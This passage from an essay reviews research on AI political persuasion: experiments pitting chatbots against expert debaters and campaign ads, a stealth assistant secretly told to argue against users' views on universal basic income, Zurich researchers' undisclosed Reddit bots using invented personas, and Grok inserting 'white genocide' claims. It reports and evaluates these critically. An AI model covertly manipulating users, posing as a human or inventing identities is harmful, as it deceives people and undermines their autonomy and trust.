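*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, which neither of the two studies above did. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a partner, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically took about 14 minutes.

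The best human persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which positions to argue and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

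After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
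| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last two leads come from slightly different calculations. When both are calculated the same way, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. No individual human's estimated effect was as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

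The AI's advantage came from writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The share of those claims that was false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

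In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People were therefore not just giving the answers they thought a researcher wanted, though it is easy to give away part of an unexpected pound.

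Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers went back to participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

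A propagandist would therefore have to keep talking to people. *Risks from AI persuasion* had anticipated this, arguing that a bot need not persuade anyone permanently if people trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. A fake friend could have that repeated contact, but these experiments tested single conversations with a stranger, so they can't show whether it would make the effect last.

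### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertisements campaigns already use. They ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges, and others heard the same case from a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

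The chatbots also did better when they argued against a higher minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video advertisement. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier study. Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the least.

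In that earlier study, which used an older model, the three researchers and their colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models appear to have improved. But people also spent more time with the chatbots, which typically wrote over 600 words across seven turns, and that extra time may explain some of their advantage.

Chen and colleagues also tried the fact-heavy prompt from the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations that urged some action, such as signing a petition, were more persuasive, but this is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person is already being persuaded.

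The two teams measured slightly different things. Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims, whereas Chen and colleagues had an AI rate how prominent sources and numbers were. A large number of claims might persuade people even if citing evidence for them does not. Still, GPT-5's result gives good reason to doubt that telling a chatbot to use more facts will always make it more persuasive.

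### How Alexander's claims fared

Alexander expected chatbots to trail Berenson "for many years". That forecast looks wrong, although none of these studies tested a chatbot against Berenson's own articles. The experiments with champion debaters began in October 2025, less than three years after the essay, and the debaters lost on subjects they had chosen. The AI's edge might shrink in an article, which a human writer can spend a week on, but it matched coached debaters even when it had to write at their pace. The mistaken forecast weakens the essay only a little, because the Berenson argument depends on how few people read such articles and would apply to a brilliant chatbot as well.

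Alexander's claim that people rarely change their minds on major political debates holds up best for the contest between Trump and Harris, where the shifts were smallest, and poorly on policy. Some of the 48% who switched sides might have switched anyway, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive. But both points apply equally to the human persuaders, who converted far fewer people. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade in the *Nature* study. Alexander's claim would be easier to defend if he had said that people rarely change their minds permanently after one conversation.

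Alexander was mostly right that tailoring adds little. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's existing opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had already found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages.

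*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 gave each person one of four treatments: a generic message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a "motivational interview" that drew out their own reasons for changing their mind. Most treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they do not rule out a gain as small as 0.43 points.

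Argyle and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the *Science* study, which found that conversation beats a written message by around three points. Their model was older and their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, which may explain the difference. They caution that longer or repeated conversations might work better.

The tailoring experiments tested only whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it knows things about someone beforehand. Comparisons between conversation and written messages are better evidence on whether answering a person's own doubts helps. Conversation was more persuasive, but this could be partly because it also gives the chatbot room to make more claims.

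### Getting people to talk

The participants in all these experiments had signed up for a study, usually for pay. In the *Science* study, they could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people don't much mind arguing with a chatbot once they have started. But people who sign up for a paid survey have already set aside the time, unlike a voter scrolling through a phone. Rand told Waldron that chatbots can persuade people only if they engage with them.

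The interaction-time argument is therefore only half right, because AI saves the persuader's time but the other person still has to give up a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues, who have the best evidence of AI's skill at persuasion, note in their 2026 paper that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its power to persuade, so exposure may matter more than skill. This is close to Alexander's original point.

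The experiments also provide little evidence about the Very Bad Scenario. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a machine, but they were talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. If so, real friends offer some protection against a persuasive chatbot, and a bot that people mistake for a friend could be more dangerous than any tested in these experiments.

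## Hidden bots in everyday use, 2025 and 2026

The participants who argued with chatbots in survey experiments had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. The study compared overt persuasion, in which a chatbot argues openly for a position, with stealth persuasion, in which it slips the argument into a conversation about something else.

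### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers built their own AI assistant so that they could control its instructions. They paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, on tasks such as planning trips, until they were familiar with it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly over the month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, starting in early August 2026. In the stealth group, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because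 everyday talk about work and money can easily lead to it.

The instruction allowed the assistant to raise UBI at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the person was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty. The fake friends in Alexander's Very Bad Scenario would be equally restrained, but these participants knew they were talking to a machine.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one overt conversation. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the overt effect to 21. The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full three-question scale, and the 1-point shift could easily have been chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an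 effect building up.

### Receiving and accepting the message

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. The stealth assistant had trouble getting people to do either.

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That share nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant would have had even fewer chances to bring up other political subjects, since only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion.

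Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the secret instruction affected only people who heard the argument, the effect per person reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If rarity had been the only obstacle, each person reached would have moved as far as people did in the overt conversation. The average effect across the group would then have been

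0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18 SD.

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Limited reach roughly halved the potential effect, and weak persuasion removed about four-fifths of what remained. Alexander's argument relies mainly on limited exposure, but in this experiment weak persuasion reduced the effect more, at least once the researchers had helped the assistant find openings for its message.

Length probably explains part of the difference. Stealth conversations had a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the overt one. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while many of the stealth mentions were days or weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per person reached was about 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of the overt effect. This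 result is only suggestive, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to have late openings.

More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. The third of participants with the most openings in their earlier conversations had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. But they averaged fewer than two such conversations over eight weeks, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a fake friend who raises a subject every few days.

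An earlier test on the same platform is less reassuring. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. The instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant may therefore work much better when people have already chosen to discuss the subject. They don't often choose politics. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics, public policy and social issues more broadly accounted for nearly 6%.

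Although the assistant was restrained, the stealth group rated it as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 SD. The group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and used it about as often during the study, when the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. The operator would have gained very little persuasion in return for this mild backlash.

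The payments, the unfamiliar issue and the extra economic prompts made persuasion easier in the study than it would normally be. Other features made it harder: the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A determined company could also slant the sources its chatbot searches, or push a general political outlook across many subjects, although auditors would then have more chances to catch it. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so they don't know how long either effect lasted.

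### The cost of persuading a voter

A campaign could avoid having to find openings by openly inviting people to talk about politics. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment, and priced conversations on Prolific, where people take surveys for money.

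| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta recruits | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot estimates assume that one conversation in 20 wins over a voter, because a survey experiment found an effect of about five percentage points a month later. A conversation counted even if the person wrote only one message.

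The comparison favours chatbots mainly because it discounts only the video's effect for real-life conditions. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues later found newer chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but not by nearly enough to close that gap.

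Recruitment would also be hard to expand. Fewer than one in 100 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement wrote two messages. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain around 5,500 votes. The estimates therefore give little reason to think chatbots have made mass persuasion cheap, although chatbots could be useful in a small, close race.

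### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested something closer to the Medium Bad Scenario, in which bots argue with strangers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

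*Can AI Change Your View? (2025)*, the anonymous team's draft paper, describes how the accounts worked. For each post, AI wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies, and the account typically waited about 15 minutes before posting the winner. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history.

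The accounts also used invented personas. The moderators' disclosure to the forum, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release. About 43% contained an identity claim, and 65% appealed to personal experience.

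According to the draft, r/ChangeMyView users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. Alexander had expected an off-the-shelf chatbot to struggle with the jargon and standards of an online community, but ordinary models earned deltas on 17% of posts, compared with 9% for a model trained on the forum's own successful comments. However, the forum welcomes arguments from strangers, so a bot can fit in more easily there than in a small group whose members know one another.

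Reddit's own filters seem to have caught many accounts that users had accepted as human, but too late to stop the experiment. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, although they note some confusion about the order of events. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed the experiment.

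The draft's results look dramatic. Replies tailored to the author won deltas on 18% of posts, compared with about 3% for human replies. Tailoring added only about one percentage point to the 17% achieved by ordinary models, which fits Alexander's view that its returns diminish quickly. There are several reasons not to read the 18% as a general rate of persuasion:

- People on this forum ask others to challenge their views, and a delta doesn't show that the change lasted.
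- The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that had since been deleted.
- The bots could invent whatever experience suited the argument, which an honest human could not.
- Some of the people awarding deltas may themselves have been bots.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, though the two counts may not be fully comparable. The experiment is good evidence that hidden bots can pass as people and argue effectively where people want an argument, but it provides much less evidence about bots that argue where people haven't asked for one.

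### Backlash and new defences

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The university formally warned the lead investigator. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit had banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. The team apologised and decided not to publish.

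Alexander had predicted this kind of anger with his example of a fake friend run by Pepsi. But the anger was directed at a university with a reputation to lose, and it came after the researchers had written to the moderators to confess, which a propagandist would not do.

Reddit then adopted one of the defences Alexander had suggested. In March 2026 it announced that suspicious accounts would have to prove a human was behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks would be "rare" and would begin with methods such as passkeys and Face ID. Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* reports that Reddit says it does not want to know users' real identities, but will use government identification where local rules require it. Alexander's fear that bots would become an excuse to reduce privacy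 is therefore still reasonable, though Reddit has tried to limit the intrusion.

A face scan shows that a person is present, but not that the person wrote the comments. The Zurich accounts might have passed one, because a researcher was checking every reply. Face scans should work better against someone running thousands of accounts with few staff. Digg, a smaller rival, had closed its app a few weeks earlier because it could not control a surge of bots, TechSpot reported.

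The chatbot Grok was easier to catch because in May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to worry about the companies that control chatbots. It also illustrates a difficulty for such a company, since a chatbot that raises a claim only when it is relevant will reach few people, but raising it in other conversations makes the manipulation obvious.

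People dislike AI campaigning even when nobody hides it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a possible conversation about a political issue that mattered to them. The study varied whether the conversation was with a human campaigner or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, people considered the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They also rated attempts to persuade worse than attempts to inform.

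These were reactions to a described encounter, so they do not show what people would do after discovering that a friend was a bot. They do support Alexander's view that campaigns with reputations have something to lose, but they also give campaigns a reason to conceal their use of AI. Concealment may not make the argument more persuasive. In one of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that admitted to being an AI.

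### False consensus

A 2026 article in *Science* describes the dangers of "swarms" of coordinated AI accounts, mainly false consensus, in which many accounts make an opinion look common. None of the accounts has to argue especially well for this to work. Alexander's Very Bad Scenario depends partly on the same effect.

A swarm could avoid some of the obstacles that limited the stealth assistant. Readers do not have to talk to any of the accounts, because a glance at the replies may be enough to suggest what other people think. The accounts also do not have to wait for someone to mention the right subject. They still have to get past the platform's filters, and their coordination may reveal them.

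Neither field experiment tested this danger. The stealth assistant was a single chatbot, and people knew it was an AI. On Reddit, the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread across 1,515 discussions, so the bots almost never appeared together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than the individual conversations they studied. The small effect of stealth persuasion is therefore weak evidence against the danger of swarms.

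### Scams

Alexander predicted that chatbots would mainly promote cryptocurrency scams, and the economics support him. A campaign needs many votes, each worth only a modest sum, whereas a fraudster can profit from a few victims. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation with unpaid participants recruited through Meta. At that rate, 200 conversations would cost $736, which a fraudster could recover by taking $1,000 from one of the 200 people. Real scams may take much longer conversations, but computing cost only about five cents per conversation in the study.

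The obstacles to political persuasion also matter less in fraud. Someone posing as a romantic partner or investment adviser can bring up money without waiting for a natural opening. The effect only has to last until the victim sends the money. In the Save the Children experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to give money, though only small sums and to a real charity.

This is a good argument that fake friends are better suited to fraud than to politics, but it does not establish that scams are their main use. That would require a count of bots by purpose. Business Standard reports that Reddit removes 100,000 accounts each day, but this figure combines spam with other harmful activity, so it does not provide that count.
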